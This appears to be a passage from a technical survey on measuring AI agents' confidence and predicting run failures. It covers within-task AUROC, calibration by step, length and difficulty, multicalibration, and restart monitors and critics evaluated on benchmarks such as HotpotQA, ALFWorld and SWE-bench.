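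The probe's signal comes from the individual answer, and it could help select the better of two answers. But the probe may only be detecting haste, in which case it would fail on a task where the quick answers were correct.

A limited token budget causes another confound. Bulut cut off a model's reasoning at various points and let the model continue four times from each, with about 1,000 further tokens for reasoning. Continuations from later points may succeed only because they have less reasoning left to do, which can be mistaken for a decisive insight at the point where they begin to succeed. If a solution takes 3,000 tokens, a continuation from token 2,500 can finish within the budget but one from token 500 can't, even if the reasoning was equally sound at both points.

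Bulut therefore compared each continuation with fresh attempts that had the same total number of tokens. If $p(t)$ is the success rate when continuing from token $t$ with a budget of $B$, and $R(C)$ is the success rate of a fresh attempt with $C$ tokens, the advantage of continuing is

$$p(t)-R(t+B).$$

He tested two small models on 89 mathematics problems. Continuing a partial solution had a large and stable advantage over a fresh attempt in only 3 of the 178 model-problem combinations, and in two of those a fresh attempt with 4,096 tokens could usually solve the problem. Partial solutions still saved work, since continuing beat a fresh attempt with the same total budget in all nine cases that allowed an exact comparison for long partial solutions.

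An agent's step budget could affect a score in the same way. Confidence may rise towards the end of a run because the remaining work now fits the remaining steps. An operator can use such a rise, but it doesn't show that the agent has recognised a correct approach.

### Monitors that stop and restart runs

The most favourable evidence for a run-specific signal in coding comes from a monitor designed to detect one. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built this monitor by training a small language model to read the bug report and the agent's last eight steps. The training data included pairs of runs of the same task, one successful and one failed, matched by their progress through the run. The model also learned to estimate how many of the initially failing tests the agent's current code would pass. Runs last at most 100 steps, and the monitor raises no alarms in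 the first 20 because they were too noisy.

Wang and colleagues tested it on 100 tasks with five runs each and compared it with a rule based only on the step count. They set each to stop a chosen share of the runs that would have succeeded. For the agent based on Qwen3.6-27B:

| Target share of successful runs stopped | Failed runs stopped by the monitor | Failed runs stopped by the step-count rule | Tokens saved by the monitor | Tokens saved by the rule |
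|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30.5% | 19.8% | 20.4% | 11.4% |
| 25% | 68.3% | 50.9% | 49.0% | 33.7% |

The monitor therefore adds information beyond length. Wang and colleagues also tested it with parts of its input removed. With a 15% target, it caught 58.1% of failures with the full input, 48.5% without the bug report and 44.9% without the recent steps. The recent steps matter, but they can reflect a hard task as well as a bad run. Wang and colleagues pool runs of different tasks in this comparison and report no within-task AUROC.

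Their restart experiments allow a rough check. If alarms were unrelated to which runs of a task were going wrong, replacing a stopped run with a fresh one would leave the expected number of successes unchanged, because both would be random draws from the same task's runs. If alarms picked out bad runs, restarting should increase that number.

With the 25% target, the monitor stopped 194 of 500 runs, of which 114 would have failed and 80 would have succeeded. Based on the reported rates, fresh attempts succeeded on about 23 of the 114 and failed on about 22 of the 80. The net gain was one run, or 0.2 percentage points. Across all six combinations of three models and two alarm settings, fresh restarts gained 0.2 to 2.6 points, which is consistent with a weak signal within tasks.

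Restarts worked better when the new run could inspect and reuse the stopped run's edits. The success rate for Qwen3.6-27B then rose from 66.6% to 71.8%. Because the alarms were the same, the additional gain came from the edits, not from better detection of bad runs.

Srinivasan and colleagues adapted the monitor and measured its within-task AUROC. On 16,818 pairs from 859 mixed SWE-rebench tasks, the AUROC was 0.50 after 20,000 tokens, with an interval from 0.48 to 0.51. They left out the training on test progress and checked each run only once, fairly early, so this result doesn't show how well the original monitor works later in a run.

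They also used recorded runs to simulate restarts under a total budget of 75,000 tokens. Restarting the runs with the worst scores changed the success rate by −0.66 to +1.98 points compared with restarting the same share at random. In an exact decomposition, choosing between runs of the same task accounted for only −0.11 to +0.24 points of this difference, and the choice of which tasks to restart accounted for the rest. A monitor can therefore do better than random restarts even if it can't tell a failing run from a successful run of the same task.

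Methods that use more computation find early differences between runs. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* repeatedly continued runs from intermediate points and found 30 runs with a point where starting over looked better than continuing, on average at step 7. Of 240 real restarts, 39% succeeded, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing. The 26% may be somewhat too low because the method selected points where continuing looked bad. Task difficulty can't explain the gap, since both figures concern the same tasks. Some runs therefore go wrong early, but detecting this took many extra runs, and a monitor that only reads the record may not be able to detect it.

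### Tasks with only one outcome

Within-task AUROC excludes every task that the model always solved or always failed, and these are often the majority. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), which tests agents on scientific code, 28.0% of model-task pairs had both a success and a failure within three attempts. In *GPT-6-Astra Lights Up Embodied Navigation* (2026), the model attempted 100 navigation tasks six times each, three times at each of two reasoning settings. It always succeeded on 62 tasks, always failed on 8 and had mixed results on 30.

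A small agent on hard tasks has the opposite problem. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent failed all eight runs on 83 of 128 tasks. It may be able to solve some of these occasionally, since an agent that succeeds one time in ten has a 43% chance of failing eight times in a row. Modified versions of the agent later solved seven of the 83 at least once.

Within-task AUROC leaves out tasks that the model always or never solves, but these tasks matter to an operator. Stopping an agent that is stuck in a loop on a task it can never solve doesn't raise within-task AUROC, even though it saves money. False alarms on tasks that the model always solves don't lower the score either. A monitor could rank the runs of the 30 mixed navigation tasks perfectly and still interrupt half of the runs on the 62 tasks that the model always solves. Researchers can check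 for this by reporting the false-alarm rate on always-solved tasks separately.

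## Is confidence calibrated for short and long runs alike?

An operator may stop any run whose stated chance of success falls below 40%. This works only if the stated probability matches the success rate among similar runs, and a good match over all runs doesn't guarantee that.

Suppose an agent makes 100 short runs, of which 90 succeed, and 100 long runs, of which 30 succeed. A forecast of 60% for every run equals the overall success rate, so its pooled ECE is 0. But it is 30 points too low for the short runs and 30 points too high for the long ones, and the operator would stop none of them. The table compares it with two better forecasts:

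| Forecast | Short runs | Long runs | Pooled ECE | ECE within each group | Pooled AUROC | AUROC within short and long runs | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall success rate | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.240 |
| Success rate of the group | 90% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.150 |
| Group rate plus evidence from the run | 100% for half, 80% for half | 50% for half, 10% for half | 0 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.78, 0.74 | 0.125 |

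Forecasting each group's own success rate gives perfect calibration in both groups and raises pooled AUROC to 0.81. But every long run still gets the same forecast, so the operator can't tell which ones will fail. Adding evidence from the run improves the ranking and the Brier score but can't improve the calibration, which was already perfect. An operator needs calibration within groups, but it doesn't show that a forecast contains information about the individual run.

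### Calibration within a stratum

Pooled calibration requires that $P(Y=1\mid c=p)=p$, where $Y$ is 1 for a successful run and $c$ is the stated probability. Calibration within strata adds the stratum $G$ to the condition:

$$P(Y=1\mid c=p,\;G=g)=p\quad\text{for every } p \text{ and } g.$$

Calibration can be measured separately for each step, band of run lengths or difficulty tier. Lin and colleagues do this by step, requiring forecasts to be calibrated at each step among the runs that reach it. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) applies the same idea to conversations by measuring ECE at each turn, and finds that a user's attempts at persuasion can make calibration worse.

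We can expect a live forecast to be calibrated only on strata that someone could identify when it was made. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a forecast of an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days in one city. It rains on eight of them. The forecast was too high for the two dry days, but nobody could have identified those days in advance.

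The final length of a run raises the same problem. In the HotpotQA experiment, an agent had up to six steps per question. A forecast of 66% for every run at step 1 would be perfectly calibrated overall, but it would be 31 points too high for the 55 runs that later reached step 4 and 7 points too low for the others. Calibration by final length is a reasonable requirement only for scores computed after the run has ended.

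### Measuring it

Lin and colleagues call their pooled measure trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error, or TC-ECE. It is the usual ECE computed over checkpoints instead of runs, so it compares the probability stated at each step with the run's final outcome.

Computing it separately in each of $K$ strata gives $K$ errors, $E_1$ to $E_K$, which Lin and colleagues summarise by their average and their maximum:

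$$\text{average}=\frac{E_1+E_2+\dots+E_K}{K},\qquad \text{maximum}=\max(E_1,E_2,\dots,E_K).$$

The maximum calibration error across strata is never below the pooled error, but the average can be, because it gives a large, badly calibrated stratum the same weight as a small, well-calibrated one.

These measures use absolute errors, so they don't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. The signed gap does:

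$$\Delta_g=\text{mean stated probability in } g-\text{success rate in } g .$$

In the example with a forecast of 60% for every run, the signed gap is −0.30 for short runs and +0.30 for long ones. A gap of zero doesn't prove that a stratum is well calibrated. If an agent states 90% confidence for half the runs in a stratum and 30% for the other half, and both halves succeed 60% of the time, the signed gap is 0 but the ECE is 0.30.

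### Confidence drifts upwards relative to success

On HotpotQA, the probability of success that Qwen2.5-32B stated had a TC-ECE of 0.125. This moderate figure combines errors in opposite directions:

| Step | Runs | Mean stated probability | Success rate | Signed gap | Signed gap after one correction for all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 49.0% | 65.7% | −0.166 | −0.072 |
| 2 | 299 | 63.4% | 65.9% | −0.025 | −0.027 |
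| 3 | 256 | 84.2% | 68.0% | +0.163 | +0.014 |
| 4 | 55 | 62.4% | 34.5% | +0.278 | +0.263 |
| 5 | 29 | 55.9% | 27.6% | +0.283 | +0.316 |
| 6 | 15 | 45.3% | 13.3% | +0.320 | +0.414 |

Averaged over all 954 checkpoints, the stated probability exceeds the success rate by only about one percentage point.

The drift has two phases. From step 1 to step 3, the agent became much more confident while the success rate barely changed. After step 3, the agent lowered its stated probability, but the success rate of the remaining runs fell by more, because most of the successful runs had already ended. This second phase can occur even if the agent's judgement doesn't get worse. For example, a forecaster who stated 66% at every step would be perfectly calibrated at step 1 and 52 points overconfident at step 6.

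Lin and colleagues found an upward drift in all four experiments. For the Qwen model on HotpotQA, the early gap covers steps 1–2 and the late gap covers steps 4–6. On ALFWorld's simulated household tasks, the model's early gap covers steps 1–10 and its late gap covers steps 41–50.

| Task and model | TC-ECE | Early signed gap | Late signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.125 | −0.096 | +0.286 |
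| HotpotQA, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.248 | +0.245 | +0.608 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.209 | −0.117 | +0.420 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.650 | +0.301 | +0.832 |

Early in the run, the two Qwen models were underconfident and the other two were overconfident. Gemini was overconfident at every step, although it answered more questions correctly than Qwen2.5-32B. Its gap late in the run was estimated from only 13 checkpoints, with an interval from 0.333 to 0.843.

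The agents' confidence in individual actions was too low, unlike their forecasts for the whole task. In ALFWorld, a planning program could check whether each action had moved the agent further from its goal. Qwen's confidence in its current action was 22 points below the rate of correct actions early in the run and 31 points below it late in the run. At the same late steps, its forecast for the whole task was 42 points too high. Good calibration on one kind of confidence therefore may not carry over to the other, even for the same model at the same step.

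Li and colleagues found the opposite trend in web research. Halfway through the run, mean confidence was 77.1% and the success rate was 30.8%, with an ECE of 0.463. By the end, mean confidence had fallen to 65.0% and ECE to 0.342. Both ECEs equal mean confidence minus the success rate, so the agents were either overconfident or exactly right in every bin.

The two studies select runs differently. Li and colleagues measured progress as a share of the finished run, so the same runs appear at the halfway point and at the end. In Lin and colleagues' data, successful runs leave the sample as they finish. The agents also answered different questions. The web agents rated whether their next tool call would return useful information, so 77% was not strictly a forecast of success.

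The same confidence score can therefore mean different things to an operator at different points in a run. Averaged over Li and colleagues' models and benchmarks, 68% of runs with confidence below 80% at the halfway point failed, compared with 95% of runs with confidence below 80% at the end.

### One correction for all steps

Lin and colleagues corrected the HotpotQA forecasts with a single isotonic regression for all steps. This improved calibration mainly at the early steps, even though TC-ECE fell from 0.125 to 0.028, which looks nearly perfect. The last column of the step table shows that the gap hardly changed at step 4 and grew at steps 5 and 6.

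A single correction can't fix both early and late steps because its only input is the stated probability. The agent stated about 63% on average at step 2 and 62% at step 4, but the success rates were 66% and 35%. The correction changes a stated 62% to the same value at either step, and that value depends far more on step 2, which has 299 checkpoints, than on step 4, which has 55.

The same mechanism explains why the forecasts at step 6 got worse. Most forecasts near 50% came from step 1, where the agent was underconfident, so the correction tends to raise forecasts in that range. At step 6 the agent stated 45% on average, and the correction raised this to about 55%, although only 13% of those runs succeeded.

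### How stratified results can mislead

Chance alone produces a positive ECE, and the effect is larger in small strata. Even if a forecast of 60% is exactly right, the observed success rate will differ from 60% by an average of 12 points in a group of 10 runs, 4 points in a group of 100 and 1.2 points in a group of 1,000. ECE counts each of these differences as an error, whatever its direction. Taking the maximum over several strata then selects the largest of these errors.

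To measure this effect, Lin and colleagues simulated a forecaster that was perfectly calibrated at every step, with the same number of checkpoints per step as in the HotpotQA data. In 20,000 simulations, the maximum over the steps was typically 2.20 times the pooled value, and 95% of the ratios lay between 1.13 and 5.02. The agent's stated probability had a ratio of 2.3, typical of a calibrated forecaster. After the isotonic correction, the ratio was 9.3, well above the 95% range.

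The ratio therefore did not capture the drift in the original forecasts, which is clear from the signed gaps. The late gap was larger than the early one in all 5,000 resamples of the runs.

Researchers often leave out small strata to limit noise. Lin and colleagues computed ECE only for strata with at least 30 checkpoints, which excluded steps 5 and 6, the two with the largest signed gaps. A signed gap needs less data than ECE because it compares two averages instead of estimating an error in each of up to ten bins. With 15 runs, the success rate at step 6 has a standard error of about 9 points, much less than the signed gap of 32 points. Researchers can therefore keep small strata in the results if they report the signed gap and size of each.

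Measuring progress by share of the run completed instead of step number can change the sign of the gap. In the HotpotQA data, the first quarter includes only the 55 runs with at least four steps. If the agent began those runs with its average first-step forecast of 49%, the gap would be +0.14, compared with −0.17 at step 1 over all 300 runs. The agent was overconfident in the first and last quarters and underconfident in the middle two.

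The extra weight of long runs also affects the measured calibration error. On HotpotQA, giving every run the same total weight raised the error from 0.125 to 0.147. The effect can be much larger in ALFWorld, where Llama's corrected forecast of about 11% at every checkpoint had a TC-ECE below 0.001. With runs weighted equally, the same forecast is 21 points too low, since 31.7% of the runs succeeded.

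Combining step values into one score for the run can hide an effect of length. In *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026) measured the ECE of whole ALFWorld runs, which were limited to 50 steps. For a standard agent, the ECE was 0.306 using the last step's confidence, 0.286 using the mean and 0.255 using the minimum. The minimum is lower than the mean in any run, which reduces overconfidence in general. It also tends to fall as a run gets longer, and long runs were mostly failures in Lin and colleagues' ALFWorld experiments, so some of the improvement may come from length. Reporting the signed gap between confidence and success rate by run length would show how much each effect contributes.

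### Hard tasks and different benchmarks

People tend to be overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard–easy effect. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple explanation in which difficulty affects accuracy more directly than it affects confidence. If accuracy drops by 40 points and confidence by only 10, overconfidence grows by 30 points. To study the effect in language models, the paper introduces LifeEval, a set of questions whose difficulty can vary while other features of the task stay the same.

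Some coding agents' forecasts are so high that they can barely vary with difficulty. Kaddour and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro's estimates of its chance of success before starting work averaged 99% on SWE-bench Pro, where the models they describe solve 23–44% of tasks. A forecast of 99% for every task would be 9 points too high on tasks the agent solves 90% of the time and 69 points too high on tasks it solves 30% of the time. Overconfidence would rise with difficulty even though the agent's confidence stayed the same.

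Harder tasks can also have longer runs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) groups tasks from the web-research benchmark GAIA by its three official difficulty levels. All models were less accurate on the harder levels, and Claude and Gemini models also took significantly more actions on them. A calibration gap in long runs may therefore be due to task difficulty, and separating the two effects requires grouping runs by both length and difficulty.

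Comparisons between benchmarks have a similar problem, because ECE depends heavily on the success rate. *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?* (2026) reports an average ECE of 0.790 on GAIA for six small open models, far higher than on reasoning questions. If the models were overconfident throughout, their success rate on GAIA was at most 21%. They were confidently wrong in 41% of their answers on GAIA, compared with 15% on the reasoning questions.

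Zhang and colleagues report agents' calibration errors on three question sets, with tool use allowed. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has expert-level questions, GPQA has difficult science questions, and SimpleQA has short factual questions.

| Method | SimpleQA | GPQA | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal confidence | 0.121 | 0.454 | 0.656 |
| Last-step token confidence, temperature-scaled | 0.071 | 0.139 | 0.436 |
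| Holistic Trajectory Calibration, reduced version | 0.068 | 0.102 | 0.031 |

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of a forecast by a constant. In its usual form for a yes/no outcome, it can pull a forecast of 95% towards 50% but never below 50%. The Brier scores suggest that about 10% of the HLE runs succeeded, so even the strongest correction would leave a calibration error of roughly 0.4.

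Holistic Trajectory Calibration can go lower because its logistic regression also fits a constant term, which can capture the benchmark's success rate. Its ECE was lowest on HLE, but so was its AUROC, at 0.644. Much of the improvement on HLE could therefore come from learning that runs there usually fail, as with the group rates in the opening example.

### Corrections that use the stratum

The most direct remedy is a separate correction for each stratum. The simplest version subtracts the signed gap at the current step, so a forecast of 62% at step 4 of the HotpotQA runs becomes about 35%. A separate isotonic regression per step could also correct errors that depend on the stated probability, but it needs more data. Lin and colleagues found that a pooled correction fitted to 25 labelled runs improved TC-ECE in about three quarters of their resamples, and one fitted to 200 runs almost always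 did. However, only about ten of 200 runs would reach step 6, so a separate correction for that step would have little data.

Correcting confidence separately for each group can raise pooled AUROC, whereas a single isotonic correction can raise it only by creating ties. In the opening example, the group rates raised AUROC from 0.50 to 0.81 without any information about individual runs. Researchers should therefore compare the corrected forecast with a baseline that uses the same groups.

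Another option is to give a single calibrator the step number $t$ as an input along with the stated probability $c$:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{success})}{1-P(\text{success})}=a+b\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}+d\,t .$$

This formula has only three numbers to fit. If $b$ is zero, the stated probability adds nothing and the formula reduces to a step-count baseline. The formula assumes that every additional step changes the log-odds by the same amount, which would fit the HotpotQA runs poorly, since their success rate was flat for three steps and then fell sharply. A difficulty tier can be added to the formula in the same way. Holistic Trajectory Calibration already includes the step count among its features.

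Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Comes from Experience*, look up similar past cases instead of using fixed strata. Their method, XCONF, stores the agent's past tasks with its stated confidence and the outcome of each. For a new task, it retrieves the 50 cases most similar in both task and stated confidence, and calculates their success rate. If an agent's stated confidence is 90% on a kind of task it gets right 60% of the time, the lookup returns 60%. XCONF then gives the model the retrieved cases, prompts it for a new probability, and averages that probability with the success rate.

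Across nine benchmarks, including three for agents, XCONF had a much lower expected calibration error (ECE) than a method that samples ten answers and measures their agreement. On the agent benchmarks, declining the 10% of tasks with the lowest confidence raised the success rate on the rest by up to 8.7 points. The lookup is a local correction for difficulty, so it gives the same success rate for two runs of the same task with the same stated confidence, and only the model's revised estimate could differ between them.

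Training can also target calibration among runs of similar length or difficulty. Under Hathidara's reward for accurate confidence, the best forecast is the probability of success given everything the agent has seen, including the task and the steps so far. In ALFWorld, expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. A single overall figure could still hide a drift in calibration between early and late steps, so it would be useful to also report the signed gap between confidence and success rate at each step.

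### Multicalibration

A forecast may need to be calibrated by step, difficulty tier and task type at the same time. Fifty steps, five tiers and ten task types make 2,500 combinations, most of which would contain too few runs for a separate correction. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced to protect subgroups of people from inaccurate predictions, instead requires calibration within each step, each tier and each task type, a total of 65 overlapping groups.

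The method starts from any forecast and corrects it repeatedly. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, describe a greedy version:

1. For every group and every forecast value, compare the value with the success rate of the runs in that group that received it.
2. Find the combination with the largest product of its share of all runs and its squared error.
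3. Replace the forecast for those runs with their success rate.
4. Repeat until the remaining error in every group is below a chosen tolerance.

In the basic version, each correction lowers the Brier score by exactly the product in the second step, so the forecasts become more accurate as well as better calibrated.

A hypothetical example shows how the corrections interact. It has four equally large groups of finished runs (short runs, long runs, easy tasks and hard tasks), and every run starts with a forecast of 60%.

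| Runs | Success rate | Starting forecast | After the first correction | Final forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task, short run | 90% | 60% | 60% | 90% |
| Easy task, long run | 70% | 60% | 40% | 70% |
| Hard task, short run | 70% | 60% | 60% | 70% |
| Hard task, long run | 10% | 60% | 40% | 10% |

The forecasts for all four groups are initially off by 20 points, and we can correct the long runs first. Since 40% of them succeed, we lower their forecast to 40%, which makes it less accurate for long runs on easy tasks. The algorithm then finds that runs on easy tasks with a forecast of 40% succeed 70% of the time, and corrects those runs separately. After four more corrections like this, every forecast is right.

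Multicalibration offers no guarantee for groups that nobody has listed. Fedorova and colleagues found an example among answers to computer-security questions, after calibrating the forecasts by topic. Answers with a forecast between 70% and 80% were correct 74.7% of the time, which looks well calibrated. But only 50.0% of these answers were correct when the model's written reasoning included several plausible answers, compared with 90.6% of the rest. The average forecast was about 76% for both groups.

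Adding groups based on such features of the reasoning lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% on four question sets, compared with calibration by topic alone. The experiments used single answers from Qwen3-8B. For agents, similar groups could include runs with repeated commands or failed tests, which an operator can identify during the run.

Agent evaluations may have too few runs to calibrate confidence within each group. In Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' analysis, the number of examples that is sufficient grows with the logarithm of the number of groups and in proportion to $1/(\alpha^{11/2}\gamma^{3/2})$, where $\alpha$ is the permitted error and $\gamma$ is the smallest group's share of the data. Reducing that share from 10% to 1% raises the number about 32-fold. The HotpotQA agent was most overconfident at the late steps, which are also the smallest groups. Step 6 supplied only 1.6%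 of the checkpoints.

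## When should length and difficulty be adjusted for?

A forecaster may use any true information, and calibrating a forecast by step or difficulty tier uses length and difficulty as evidence. Calling them confounds may therefore seem wrong. If an agent usually fails hard tasks, a score that gives those tasks high uncertainty is correct, and removing the effect of difficulty would make it worse.

Weather forecasters have met this objection. Hamill once published a curve that made five-day wind forecasts look far better than experience suggested. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, traced such results to pooling places with different climates. In their example, the weather on two small islands varies at random from day to day, so the best possible forecast is each island's long-run frequency. Suppose the temperature is above zero on 84% of days on one island and 16% on the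 other. Forecasting those percentages every day gives no information about which days will be warm on either island, but it produces a pooled AUROC of 0.84 and a Brier score of 0.13, compared with 0.25 for a constant forecast of 50%.

Someone choosing which island to visit needs a forecast based on climate, and Hamill and Juras don't conclude that forecasters should ignore climate. They recommend scoring forecasts separately for each climate and then averaging the results. For 25 winters of US precipitation forecasts, this lowered one common skill score from 0.415 to about 0.28. They also recommend checking that a forecast based on climate alone scores zero skill. Pooled AUROC fails the equivalent check for agents, since run-blind predictors can score above 0.9.

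Task difficulty helps predict whether an agent will fail, but it is a confound when testing whether a score detects what went wrong in a particular run.

### Matching the score to the decision

| Decision or claim | What the score must predict | Role of difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Choose which tasks to attempt, or decline one | How often the model solves the task | Needed |
| Send a task to a stronger model | How much more often the stronger model solves it | Needed, for both models |
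| Stop, restart or correct a run | Whether this run is going worse than other attempts at the task | Not enough |
| Claim that an agent recognises its own errors | Failure, beyond what difficulty and length predict | Confound |

Difficulty still matters when an operator considers stopping a run, but a run-blind score could have given that warning before the run began.

Shi and Assunção distinguish three causes of failure that call for different actions. If the task is hard, the operator should stop or ask a person. If the model is weak, a stronger one may help. If the model can solve the task but this attempt went wrong, the operator should retry.

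In a toy example, a model solves easy tasks 90% of the time and hard tasks 10% of the time. In 100 runs of each kind, it fails 10 easy tasks and 90 hard ones. Retrying the failures would produce about nine successes in each group, but this takes 10 retries for the easy tasks and 90 for the hard ones. A difficulty score flags the hard tasks and misses the easy failures, where a retry is much more likely to succeed.

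Choosing between models takes more than a difficulty score. Shi and Assunção compared seven models on SWE-bench Verified. The best model solved 76.8% of the tasks, while 86.8% were solved by at least one of the seven. Chance can produce such a gap even when one model is the best choice for every task, so the gap is only weak evidence that an operator could gain by sending each task to the model that suits it. If one model has a 70% chance of solving each task and another has a 60% chance, at least one succeeds 88% of the time, although the first is always the better choice. Running the first model twice would give a 91% chance of at least one success.

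Shi and Assunção used the issue text to choose a model for each new task, which gained 0.41 percentage points over always using the best model (interval −1.83 to 2.85). Sending every failed task to a fixed second model gained 6.91 points, but this assumes perfect knowledge of which runs failed, and the gain came from having a second attempt. Switching models within the group could not have helped with 45% of the failures, which occurred on tasks that all seven models failed.

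### What difficulty is worth under a token budget

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget to compare the value of choosing tasks with that of stopping runs. Each time a policy picks a task, the simulation draws one of the task's recorded runs at random, subtracts its tokens from the budget and records its outcome. A policy can't pick a solved task again. The result is the number of tasks solved before the budget runs out.

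The simplest policy, round-robin, attempts the tasks in turn. The allocation policy starts from another model's results on the same tasks. A task that the other model solved nine times out of ten starts with an estimated success rate of 83%, and one that it solved once out of ten starts with 17%. The policy then draws a plausible success rate for each task at random, divides it by the task's mean cost and attempts the task with the highest result. It updates its estimates after each attempt. The random draws, a technique called Thompson sampling, ensure that it sometimes tries tasks whose success rates are still uncertain.

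With 2 million tokens for 500 tasks, the results for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B were:

| Policy | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Round-robin | 53.0 |
| Thompson sampling, starting from the other model's results | 162.0 |
| Fixed ranking from the other model's results | 166.6 |
| Ranking from the model's own recorded success rates | 172.9 |

The other model was a good guide because the two models' success rates on the tasks had a correlation of 0.863.

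Some of the threefold gain probably comes from differences in token use rather than difficulty, because the allocation policies favour tasks that need fewer tokens and round-robin ignores token use. Allocation used about 12,000 tokens per solved task and round-robin about 38,000. Estimating difficulty from other models' results can also make allocation worse. On SWE-rebench, Thompson sampling solved 46.1 tasks when it started from those results and 52.5 when it started with no information about difficulty.

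Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested monitoring on the other model, Laguna-XS.2. They tuned the stopping threshold on 250 tasks and tested on the other 250. The monitor, their version of Automata, judged each run after five turns. Adding it to the allocation policy solved 0.6 to 4.2 fewer tasks, depending on the budget, but every interval for the difference included zero. Stopping runs without allocating by difficulty solved 17.2 to 49.0 fewer tasks than allocation and did no better than round-robin.

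To find out how good a monitor would have to be, they simulated monitors with a chosen within-task AUROC. Stopping runs began to help at an AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens and about 0.93 with 5 million. When the simulated monitor made more of its errors on hard tasks, the required AUROC rose to between 0.90 and 1.00. Real monitors reached only 0.50 to 0.55 this early in a run. On SWE-rebench, even a perfect monitor didn't help at budgets of 2 to 10 million tokens and began to help only at 25 million.

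A simple calculation suggests why the requirement is so high. Suppose a run needs another 8,000 tokens to finish, and tokens spent on other tasks solve one task per 16,000 on average. Stopping the run frees enough tokens to solve half a task on average, so stopping is worthwhile only if the run's chance of success is below 50%. If the model solves the task 90% of the time, the odds of success start at 9 to 1, and stopping requires evidence that is more than nine times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. If the model solves the task 60% of the time, evidence that is just over 1.5 times as common is enough.

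A policy that allocates by difficulty uses much of a small budget on tasks the model usually solves, which leaves a monitor few failures to catch. With a larger budget, the policy also reaches harder tasks, which may be why the required AUROC falls.

These thresholds apply to particular benchmarks and budgets, and nobody intervened in a live run. The replayed policies also used information that an operator may lack, namely each task's mean cost, which Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues calculated from all the recorded runs, and immediate confirmation of whether an attempt had succeeded. Without hidden tests, an operator might move on from a task that the agent had only appeared to solve. The monitor checked each run after five turns, and a later check might work better because evidence about a run tends to accumulate.

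### An accurate critic that lowered success

Monitoring can do harm even if the predictions are accurate, because an intervention may derail a run that would have succeeded. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model as a critic that predicts mid-run whether the run will fail. Its AUROC on new tasks was 0.94. In most experiments, they intervened when the critic's predicted probability of failure exceeded 60%. They either undid the latest action and let the agent try again, or let the action stand and added a warning. Each run was limited to 15 actions and three interventions.

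They tested both interventions with and without calibrating the critic. Even the best of these four versions often lowered the success rate:

| Benchmark | Agent's model | Success without the critic | Success with the best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% |
| HotpotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% |
| HotpotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% |
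| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 31.1% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% |

Let $p$ be the failure rate without the critic, $r$ the share of those failures that become successes with it, and $d$ the share of successes that become failures. The change in the success rate is

$$pr-(1-p)d,$$

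which is positive only if $p>d/(r+d)$.

For MiniMax on HotpotQA, Vasudev and colleagues estimated that intervening only in runs that would otherwise fail would raise success from 64% to 68%. This implies that $r$, the share of failing runs that the critic rescues, is about 11%. Success actually fell to 38.5%, which implies that $d$, the share of successful runs that the critic turns into failures, is about 46%. At these rates, the critic would help only if the agent failed more than 81% of its tasks, but it failed 36%.

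In ALFWorld, where failures are common, the calculation can predict a gain instead. A pilot with Qwen on 50 tasks gave a failure rate of about 89%, with $r$ at 12% and $d$ at 56%. The threshold was therefore 82%, and the formula predicted a gain of about 4.5 points. The full test on 202 tasks found a gain of 2.8 points (p = 0.014). Vasudev and colleagues recommend such a pilot before deploying a critic. However, the agent solved only about five of the 50 pilot tasks without the critic, so the estimate of $d$ is rough. Both $r$ and $d$ also include ordinary variation between runs, since an agent may get a different result when it repeats a task without any intervention.

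The critic's AUROC may partly reflect difficulty and length, because it pools samples from runs of 21 test tasks. On HotpotQA with Qwen, the success rate was 57% with no intervention, 51% when the critic chose when to intervene, and 49% when interventions were equally frequent but random. The critic was therefore little better than chance at choosing when to intervene.

Nearly all of the harm came from interventions at the first two steps, in runs where the agent would have succeeded immediately. At that point, the critic had little to judge besides the task. When an intervention undid a correct first answer, the agent often abandoned that answer and searched unnecessarily.

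Even with perfect knowledge of which HotpotQA runs would fail, intervening would have gained only an estimated 4.0 to 7.7 points. Running the agent twice and always choosing the better finished run would have gained 6.7 to 11.0 points. Choosing between finished runs also avoids disrupting them, and it uses confidence at the point where Li and colleagues found it most informative in web research.

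### When adjusting for length removes the signal

A researcher who wants evidence about the run itself might hold length fixed as well as difficulty. This can remove the signal the researcher is looking for, because an error can make a run longer.

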